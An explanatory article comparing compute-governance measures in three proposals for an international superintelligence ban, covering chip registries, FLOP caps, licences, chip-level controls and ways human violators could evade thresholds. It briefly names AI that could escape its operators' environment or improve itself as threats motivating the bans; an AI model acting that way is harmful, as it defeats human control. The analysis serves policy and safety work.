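# Chip registries and monitored data centers in proposals for an international superintelligence ban

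## Why proposals for a halt track computer chips

A halt proposal is a plan to ban the development of artificial superintelligence worldwide until stated conditions are met. No international agreement to do this exists. In these proposals, superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Proponents believe that the builders of such an AI would lose control of it and that human extinction could follow. Their plans differ in many ways, but in all of them governments would count the specialized chips that AI companies use, limit how much computing any one project may do, and send inspectors to the data centers that house the chips.

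Three of these plans are detailed enough to examine. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the staff of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes national laws and then international institutions to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Companies would need licences for AI projects above certain amounts of computation, and the law would ban some abilities outright, including an AI's ability to improve itself.

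Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to stop both superintelligence and any AI that is highly capable, autonomous and general. He would cap the computation that goes into an AI system, enforce the cap partly through security functions built into the chips, and make companies strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems.

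Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, drafted a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit large training runs, gather most AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

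### What a halt would forbid, and why

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI whose abilities exceed the human level so far that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not apply that test in time, since only the catastrophe itself would conclusively prove that an AI met it. Under the draft, the parties therefore presume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can check those limits because they are set in amounts of computation.

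The case for a halt rests on the claim that AI is hard to control. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers do not write an AI model's behavior line by line. An automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell from them how the model will act in unfamiliar circumstances. Experts disagree about how much danger follows. In a 2023 survey that the team cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The team argues that no other field would tolerate a 10 percent risk of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will find a halt hard to justify, and tracking chips cannot resolve that disagreement.

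The proposals are international because a country that stopped alone would gain little. The MIRI team estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a vast set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Computers repeatedly run the network on a huge body of text or other data, measure its errors, and adjust each number slightly to reduce them. Developers usually start with pre-training on general data, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as running the network to answer a typed question.

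Both consume computation, which people in the field call compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. The two are easy to confuse, but a legal limit on one has a different effect from a limit on the other.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI quotes an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2023) estimated that about the same amount of computation was enough to perform well on a wide range of basic intellectual tasks.

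### Why the rules concern chips

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer a law against dangerous abilities, but they propose limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. ControlAI's staff also acknowledge this unpredictability in the opening pages of *A Narrow Path*. Testing after training comes too late because a finished model is a file that people can copy. Once a dangerous one exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes far more intrusive measures.

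Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Over the past decade, the compute used to train the leading models roughly doubled every six months, and the models improved with it. But compute is an imperfect proxy, because the same amount yields more capability every year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-4 used, and Scher and colleagues still place V3 near the state of the art in August 2025. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore permits steadily more capable models unless someone keeps lowering it or slows the research behind these efficiency gains.

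Computation is easier to track than any alternative because it requires physical objects. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily, and can be altered by anyone. Chips are expensive, and very few organizations can make them. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a fuller list of reasons to verify AI through compute: frontier models require it, large quantities of it are hard to hide, governments can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and a small number of companies control it. The brief is not wholly independent support for MIRI's plan, since Scher took part in the expert roundtable that informed it.

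The concentrated supply chain is the strongest reason to track chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Few companies supply the memory components. In a 2023 Asterisk article about a chip registry, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could produce advanced AI chips. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. A registry could store that number with the owner's name and update the entry at every sale, much as governments register cars.

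This concentration gives governments control over future chips, but much less over chips that customers already own. That control may also weaken, because Scher and colleagues expect that the longer an agreement takes, the more the bottlenecks could loosen and the hardware could spread.

### How long a training run takes

A limit on chips works as a limit on training only because the two are connected by simple arithmetic:

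training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so utilization is well below 100 percent.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 23 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip commonly used for comparison in this field. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 50 percent utilization, 10,000 of them perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ per second and finish the run in about 2 million seconds. The same run would take 234 days on 1,000 chips and more than six years on 100. At the price MIRI's team gives for 2025, around $500,000 for 16 chips, the 10,000 chips would cost some $310 million, not including buildings or electricity.

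A halt needs two rules that follow from the formula, a cap on the total FLOP of a training run and a cap on the number of chips that anyone may operate without supervision. The second cap would make an illegal run on unsupervised chips take too long to be worth attempting. Training time is also part of what arms-control specialists call breakout time, the time a violator needs to achieve the forbidden result after deciding to cheat.

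Each term in the formula is less exact than it looks. Speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the run above to about 12 days, and *Close the Gates* warns that performance can vary tenfold with precision and chip architecture. A cap therefore has to specify how to count computation, or two honest inspectors could reach different totals.

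A 2023 essay in Asterisk roughly estimated that 10,000 laptops running for a month could supply the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It called this infeasible because a model of that size does not fit on one laptop and the connections between laptops are slow. Methods for training across scattered machines would weaken any rule that depends on finding large buildings, so MIRI's draft would restrict research on them.

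Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the reduction would be 27-fold, and about 370 chips could do in 23 days what had taken 10,000 chips the same time. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters. This is why the team proposes restricting research as well as hardware. The research restrictions are the most contested part of their plan, and they call such a step "normally a bad idea".

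### Four tasks for compute tracking

A halt depends on four tasks that writers often group together as compute governance, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. For each task, the table lists some of the tools that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded for technological readiness.

| Task | What governments have to establish | Some tools, with readiness |
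|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Where AI chips are, how many there are and who holds them | Shipment records from makers and distributors: high. Chips that report their own location: low |
| Limiting training | How much computation a lawful training run may use | Compute thresholds: high |
| Verifying use | That known chips do only lawful work | Controls at the data center: high. Controls in the chip or in software: low |
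| Excluding hidden chips | That no large cluster exists outside the register | Espionage and whistleblowers: high |

A grade of "high" means only that a method faces no technological obstacle. Governments have used spies for centuries, for example, but spies still miss things.

Inspectors cannot check chips without knowing where they are. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote controls can replace that knowledge, since an owner could decline to install the update that activates the controls. Even a complete register would not show what the chips are doing. It might not show who is using them either, because a developer can rent capacity in another country's data centers, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes.

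A legal limit on training is the easiest of the four to write down, but its value depends on verifying how computers are used. The same cluster can serve millions of customers one day and train a new model the next, so an outside observer who sees only that a data center is busy learns little about whether its owner has broken the limit. But developers do not want inspectors to read their code and data, which are among their most valuable secrets.

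To exclude hidden chips, governments have to show that none exist, and no number of clean inspections can rule out another site. A large register does not reduce the danger, which depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as the MIRI team stresses. In the example above, 10,000 hidden H100s finish the run in 23 days whether the rest of the world owns one million chips or a hundred million. Suspicion would exist even if nobody cheated. The team expects China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

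### The position in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss AI risk, but they have not taken up any of these four tasks together. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a regular dialogue about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November, and will set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The quoted passages include no cap on training runs, no count of chips and no inspections.

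The White House's name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", can mislead. Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. The dialogue covers AI in general and has no connection with the machines that halt proposals would forbid. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two presidents had agreed on the new word, but the Chinese government's text keeps "AI".

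On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

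That is far from a ban, but MIRI does not expect states to adopt one immediately. It suggests that countries first jointly promise not to use AI for attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, while each starts to track its own AI hardware. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, periodically disclose information about their hardware, and give advance notice of major training runs. Negotiated limits on training would follow. The incident channel resembles the secure channels in the second stage. The later stages depend on a joint count of chips, which the two governments' September announcement did not include.

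## A Narrow Path and its licences for large-scale computing

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts with national law, so a government could adopt the first part without waiting for a treaty. Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge announced the three-phase plan in October 2024. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to stop the development of AI that people cannot control. In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions so that these controls survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue groups to build superintelligence. Phase 2, Flourishing, is for research on powerful AI that stays under human control.

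Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, which the paper says its measures should do if governments execute them correctly. A company that crosses one of the plan's computing thresholds needs a licence, which a regulator may grant, so the thresholds are milder than the "20-year moratorium" on the most powerful models that some readers describe. The outright prohibitions concern what an AI system can do.

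### Three licences

ControlAI turns the plan into advice for governments in two documents, which contain the same three licences and the same threshold figures. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) was submitted to the US government while it was drafting an AI action plan. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a short brief for any country.

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | What the holder must do |
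|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of AI models | A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Present a detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers | Speed above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None in FLOP | Declare the purpose and sector; seek fresh approval if the model gains significant abilities |

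GPT-4 was the first model to pass the training threshold. The compute threshold, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, would cover much smaller operators. About 101 H100s reach it, counted in 16-bit arithmetic. At the price MIRI's team gives, they cost a little over $3 million, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford. ControlAI makes no exception for data centers that do no AI work.

The application licence covers changes to finished models that the other two licences might miss. Further training can make a model considerably more capable while using far less computation than the original run, so it might cross neither licence's threshold. ControlAI would therefore require new approval when a modification adds significant abilities, and would automatically approve new applications that closely resemble existing ones. The licence is also a response to members of Congress who want to regulate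 AI sector by sector. Without it, a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for one narrow use.

A Narrow Path proposes four prohibitions that apply to every AI system, however little computation went into it. Nobody may build an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, one that can escape the environment its operators designed for it, or one that improves other AI systems. Developers also may not build or release an AI without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities.

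The rule against AIs improving AIs has drawn the most criticism. The plan forbids AIs from playing a major role in AI research but allows trivial help, such as correcting typing errors. One critic doubted that anyone could maintain that boundary, because many programmers already let an AI draft a function and then edit it. After the plan was published, a co-author replied that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimization, and not code that people write. A reader pointed out that this definition seems to include nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The reader has a point, since training is a form of mathematical optimization. The definition exempts ordinary software but does little to ease the restriction on AI companies.

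### The regulators

A national regulator in each country would issue the licences. Several governments already have an AI safety institute, a public body that studies advanced AI, and ControlAI wants to turn these institutes into independent agencies with legal powers. Within the agency, an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise it. If a developer broke one of the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law.

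The American version is more detailed. ControlAI recommended a permanent law that would take the US institute out of the Department of Commerce and put a panel of commissioners in charge, on the model of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, for staggered terms. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the agency, as industry fees partly fund the Food and Drug Administration.

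### Why the plan limits speed as well as total FLOP

A training licence on its own depends on the developer's honesty. Outsiders cannot see total FLOP build up over weeks or months inside a data center, and a developer who means to pass 10²⁵ FLOP illegally will not apply for a licence. A cluster's speed is easier to establish, because the equipment exists before the run begins and the data center's operator knows what is installed.

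The compute licence also gives the regulator a second source of information, because licensed providers must track their hardware and check the customers who rent it, a duty that banks call "know your customer". For example, a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, needs no training licence. But finishing it in 60 days at 50 percent utilization would take about 1,170 H100s, nearly twelve times the compute threshold, so the data center would need a licence. The regulator could then learn who had rented the chips, although it would have no grounds to stop the run unless the model broke one of the four prohibitions.

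Limiting speed also slows down anyone who stays outside the system. By the training-time formula, a cluster at the compute threshold needs 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 percent utilization. At 100 percent, which no real cluster achieves, it would need 3.2 years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 50 percent would take 63 years. A violator with only 100 chips therefore poses no immediate threat when the law takes effect, at least for training a large model from scratch.

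That margin depends on how regulators measure speed and count sites. ControlAI gives the threshold in FLOP per second without naming a precision. The law might measure speed in a format in which the chips run ten times slower than in the format used for training, a gap within the range that *Close the Gates* gives. An owner could then keep about 1,000 H100s without a licence and finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 234 days. An owner could also do this by spreading the chips over ten buildings, if the law counted each building separately. The licence applies to "cloud service providers and data centres", which leaves open whether ten small sites under one owner count as one.

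Better algorithms shorten the time further, even if no one tries to get around the limits. The table shows how long someone with the largest unlicensed cluster would need to match what 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today, depending on how long they wait before starting. It assumes that the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

| Wait before the run | FLOP needed | Length of the run | Total time |
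|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 months | 2.7 years |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 months | 3.2 years |

Waiting about two years is best, cutting the total time from 6.3 years to 2.7. Waiting even one year also keeps the run below the training threshold, so it needs no licence of either kind. After five years of the same trend, the run would take less than ten days. The trend may not last that long, and the calculation assumes that the improvements reach the person running the cluster, as published research would. Still, one reader of the plan called this its main weakness, because governments cannot easily block better algorithms by regulating and monitoring large data centers.

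The AI Safety Board could respond by lowering the thresholds. To keep the 6.3-year margin after three years of such progress, it would have to cut the compute threshold from 101 H100s to about four, half the number in Nvidia's standard eight-chip server. The regulator would then have to license the owners of single machines, not just supervise a few hundred large data centers. The alternative is to limit ordinary human research into better algorithms, which ControlAI does not propose.

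### Existing chips, inspections and undeclared clusters

Existing data centers that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence just as new ones would, and their operators would have to track the chips inside. ControlAI's record of chips therefore starts with the operators. Its two documents do not require manufacturers to report each chip they sell, and they have no rule for chips in a warehouse, on their way to a buyer or in a cluster just below the threshold, so smugglers and resellers would have few dealings with the regulator.

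*A Narrow Path* would let the government call on a cloud provider or developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A reader asked whether a company would act quickly enough when a shutdown would cost it money, and suggested that the regulator should be able to shut models down itself, with companies free to sue if it did so needlessly. The plan also mentions hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in the chips that could make a shutdown less dependent on the company.

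Neither of ControlAI's documents mentions inspectors. ControlAI expects the regulator to monitor the development of models "proactively and iteratively", but it would do this through the licensing process, which reaches only those who apply. The documents give the regulator no explicit right to enter an undeclared site and set no deadline for owners to report what they have. The regulator could not impose the penalties, which are severe, on an operator it does not know about.

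ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* does not give anyone the job of looking for undeclared clusters. The American regulator would study threats and could pass its analysis to the intelligence agencies, and the AI Safety Board would ask those agencies for their views. That could grow into a search for hidden sites. As written, though, the licences deal mainly with companies that have offices and customers, and these companies have reason to comply because they would otherwise lose their business. A government that wanted to run a secret project could exempt itself from its own licensing law, and national regulators have no authority over other countries' governments.

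### The treaty phase and the veto

Phase 1 is meant to deal with those governments. In November 2024 the futurist David Wood chaired a webinar on the plan, with Miotti on the panel, and later published the audience's questions with some answers in *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024). One question quotes the plan's description of an Executive Board resembling the UN Security Council. Major member states and supranational organizations would have permanent seats and a veto over the board's decisions, and a wider Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority.

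The questioner thought the vetoes would make wide compliance impossible and push other states to the economic margins. They cited the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and blamed the veto for its failure. If inspectors or spies found an undeclared chip cluster in a country with a permanent seat, that country could block the board's response. The states with permanent seats would probably include the ones most able to build superintelligence.

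Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, a research charity, answered that governments could agree much faster if they kept the veto. He suggested an early treaty that would be enough for Phase 0, and a stronger one in the style of the Baruch Plan to secure the long term. His argument depends on urgency, since a weak treaty soon may be worth more than a strong one too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. But the early treaty would have to work when trust between the parties was lowest and a violator's chips might already exist, which is when a veto does the most damage.

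Another participant worried that if governments dealt with the concentration of power only after stopping dangerous development, one or two states or individuals might by then have entrenched themselves for decades. Whitfield thought work on Phase 1 could begin before Phase 0 was complete. He still put the pause first, because he thought governments that had achieved it would be able to stand up to the large technology companies.

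A treaty can also set a fixed ceiling instead of using licences. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets a Moratorium Threshold, an amount of computing power beyond which no party may develop AI, and a Danger Threshold that obliges states to regulate. It borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A fixed ceiling is simpler to inspect, because no regulator can have granted permission to exceed it. ControlAI's licences leave more to judgment, so they depend more on who makes the decisions.

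### The test of Chinese regulators

The question of whether national regulators could be independent enough came up in June 2025, when Apart Research, which organizes AI safety research contests, held a sprint with ControlAI to red-team the plan, or deliberately look for weaknesses in it. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed all six Phase 0 policies and concluded that the definitions were vague, the policies on AI abilities were technically unsound, and states would need more incentives to sign.

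Another entrant examined how the plan would work in China. The plan calls for national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", and it would let them stop training runs, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The entrant argued that an agency in a one-party state could not use such powers against the wishes of the leadership or the businesses it favors. Small concessions, such as an under-reported training run, would come first, and eventually a company might approach superintelligence with the regulator unaware or complicit.

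The entrant's examples come from other industries. Attempts to regulate China's power sector independently ran into trouble in the early 2000s. In 2020 the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, shortly before trading was due to begin. The Ant case suggests that Chinese regulators respond to political priorities, but it shows that the state can stop one of its most powerful companies within days when the leadership wants to. A halt that the leadership supported could be very well enforced.

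Local governments pose a more practical problem for chip tracking. Local officials in China gain from growth and investment, and a data center brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. Officials might likewise leave a favored local company's chips out of their reports.

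The entrant also expected companies to evade the rules. The online retailer Pinduoduo had built apps that exploited weaknesses in the Android operating system to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps, and its internal oversight was too weak to prevent this. In the essay's scenario, a laboratory trains several models below the threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merges them into a much more capable one. This is the weakest of the cases, because the entrant offers no evidence that separately trained models would combine so well. Evasion through more efficient training seems more plausible, given DeepSeek's V3.

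The entrant would replace the demand for independence with one for competence and results that outsiders can verify. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators sit within ministries led by the Communist Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects facilities under treaty. If that works for AI, the licences matter less than the foreign inspectors who check them, which ControlAI's national framework lacks. The entrant also warned that China's reasons to comply could weaken as it learns to make advanced chips at scale, because it would lose less by leaving a treaty once it no longer needed imports.

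None of these cases involved AI licences, so they show how enforcement could fail in China but not how likely that is. The entrant considered an agreement with China possible and thought the United States and its AI companies might be the larger obstacle at present. Bilge and Kasten, two of the plan's authors, gave feedback on the draft, but the published essay does not include their comments.

### ControlAI's position in 2025 and 2026

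ControlAI kept the thresholds in its 2025 submission but described the international side differently. It urged the Trump administration to get countries such as the UK, France and China to accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and pay a share of the costs. The submission does not mention an Executive Board or vetoes. This framing may be sensible for an American president, but it makes the agreement look like an extension of US law, which the Chinese government would have obvious reasons to refuse.

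By 2026 some Americans were calling for a ban on new data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain why ControlAI opposes such a ban by the United States alone. Companies could build abroad, in places such as China or the United Arab Emirates. They could also spend the money on better algorithms to run in their existing data centers, which might be enough to reach superintelligence. This is a notable concession for an organization whose plan relies on computing thresholds, because it means that controls on new construction cannot be sufficient.

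A Narrow Path cites GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the original may have cost about $43,000 to develop and that an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train, nearly 600 times less. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cheaper and faster hardware accounts for part of that, so the saving from algorithms alone was smaller, at least for this small model, and the threefold rate in the table above may be too high.

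Leahy and Alfour argue that every country should ban superintelligence, even if no other country does, and that countries should jointly regulate and monitor its "precursors", such as chips and current AI systems. The agreement would take effect only when enough countries had joined, so that none had to disarm first. This partly answers the complaint that the 2024 plan gave states too little reason to sign.

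The article also proposes penalties for countries outside the agreement, including export controls against a state that builds data centers "above a certain level" and sanctions or embargoes against one that automates too much of its economy. It states that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. It calls for "strict mutual verification and monitoring" but gives no new figure in FLOP and no inspection procedure. A government considering sanctions or force against a suspected violator would need much better evidence than a licensing office can supply.

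## Keep the Future Human and its controls built into chips

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that AI chips measure their own work, report it to a regulator and shut down if permission to continue does not arrive. The regulator would then get its information from the hardware, whereas a licensing office relies mostly on what applicants tell it. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralized than his own plan. He would endorse it too, but he expects it to need even more political will.

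### What Aguirre would forbid

The outright ban covers any system that exceeds either of two caps on computation. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence. He doubts that they would prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they would have to be quite low to do so. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. For AGI, he relies on safety rules and liability. In the *Appendixes*, he sorts AI systems into five risk tiers.

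| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus a kill switch nobody can remove |
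| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The RT-4 ban would last until an international agreement lifted the cap. A company could legally build an AGI under RT-3 if it could guarantee that the system was safe and controllable. No developer can do that today, so RT-3 would in effect ban such systems unless regulators accepted weaker evidence.

Sorting systems into the lower tiers takes judgment. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. He lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Under his table, MuZero's developer would have had to register it before training, but GPT-4's developer would not. Officials would argue more over such cases than over whether a FLOP count exceeds a cap.

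The liability rules are meant for the period before regulators are ready. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and Aguirre thinks legislatures could clarify liability much faster. Anyone who built or ran an AGI would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so each responsible company could owe the full damages. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order dangerous work to stop.

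Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. They could also claim a safe harbor for small systems, with a ceiling of at most a tenth of the caps. Aguirre concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale public risks. Courts would not survive a sufficiently bad failure, and a company that expects to succeed may ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

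Much of the present industry would remain legal. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

### Two caps and a reporting duty

The caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP for total computation and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for speed. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is one hundredth of each cap. ControlAI's plan also has a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would require a licence above that level, whereas Aguirre would require only a report.

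A cluster running at the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That cluster would contain about 100,000 H100s, counted in 16-bit arithmetic. Leading developers typically train on more chips than that, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

When Aguirre published his essay, no AI system had used 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap he proposed. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ in 2023. If the computation used to train leading models has kept doubling every six months, it would have grown a hundredfold in a little over three years, so the cap would have begun to limit the largest training runs in about 2026.

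Aguirre puts the reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at about 1,000 H100s, or only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth some $5 million. Better hardware alone would not explain a tenfold gain in one generation, which probably comes from counting the B200's work in a less precise number format. To address this, he would have a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define exactly how to count FLOP. Even with a fixed definition, faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and Aguirre acknowledges that the system might eventually cover individual chips.

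*Keep the Future Human* counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation, training and any later fine-tuning. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁵ FLOP, a technique called distillation. The small model's total is 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times the compute used in the last run. ControlAI's proposal would cover such a model only if it gained significant abilities or the last run was itself large enough.

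Under this method, if a developer trains several models and people decide which to discard, the discarded runs do not count toward the model it keeps. A company could therefore use 20 times the cap on experiments and stay within the law, provided that people chose the winner and no single run exceeded the cap. The method also requires a developer to know the history of every model that its own model learned from, and a competitor may keep that history secret.

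Reports would begin as documented estimates, filed every quarter. Later they would include figures signed by the hardware, and eventually every model output would carry a certified total and speed of computation.

### Why the plan limits inference

A cap on training alone would let the owner of a finished model run it at any speed. Aguirre argues that the most capable systems need huge amounts of computation to run as well as to train. An operator can let a model work longer on each problem, run it faster than a person could think, or connect many copies into one system. If one H100 could run a model at human speed, a cluster at Aguirre's cap on computing speed could run 100,000 cooperating copies. That makes his starting figure look permissive, and he says regulators should adjust it.

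The main provision limits "the total compute going into any AI model output", so it seems to restrict long-running work as well as training. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have 10²⁶ left, which it would use up in about 12 days if it kept building on its own output at the maximum speed. The count would restart only when a person significantly changed the input, so the rule would limit how long an AI could work without people. The table of risk tiers, however, applies the same cap only to training, which would let the system continue indefinitely. Legislators would have to choose between the two versions.

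Aguirre approximates a model's inference speed by the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. Under this approximation, a company that used 150,000 H100s to answer millions of unrelated questions would break the cap, even if no single answer used computation at a rate near the cap. His fuller definition divides the computation behind each new output by the time since the previous one. The company would probably comply under that definition, but a regulator would need to know which outputs depended on which others.

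### From an American pause to an international agency

Aguirre sketches how the caps might take effect. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, saying that the pause might end if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers would have to meet new hardware requirements. Any cluster with fast connections and a speed above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", who would receive data about its use.

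The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would impose the hardware rules on their own manufacturers and restrict exports to countries that did not join. Eventually the chips would report directly to the agency, which could lower the caps as algorithms improved or raise them if someone proved that larger systems were safe.

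This sequence partly addresses the objection to a purely national licensing law, because a government that exempted its own project would leave signs in the agency's data, as long as the project's chips report to the agency.

### What the chips would do

The controls depend on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer seals inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and a regulator can check the signature without learning the key. By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but several parties could share the role. For example, each permission could require signatures from three of five governments. China would be very unlikely to accept a system in which Nvidia or Washington alone could switch off its data centers.

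A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a station at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Measurements from several stations can narrow the area. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, which makes the estimate less precise, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden place unless the measurements rule that out. The check would prove to whoever runs the stations that a particular chip is in a permitted area, but would reveal nothing about what the chip is computing. It also requires an outside connection, which some developers want to remove from their data centers for security.

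Metering counts the work a chip has done. O'Gara and colleagues list several things to count, such as arithmetic operations, energy used or data moved to memory. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, are one of the simpler choices. A regulator could learn from a signed reading how much a chip had been used, but not whether it had trained a model or answered customers' questions, or how many other chips had worked on the same task.

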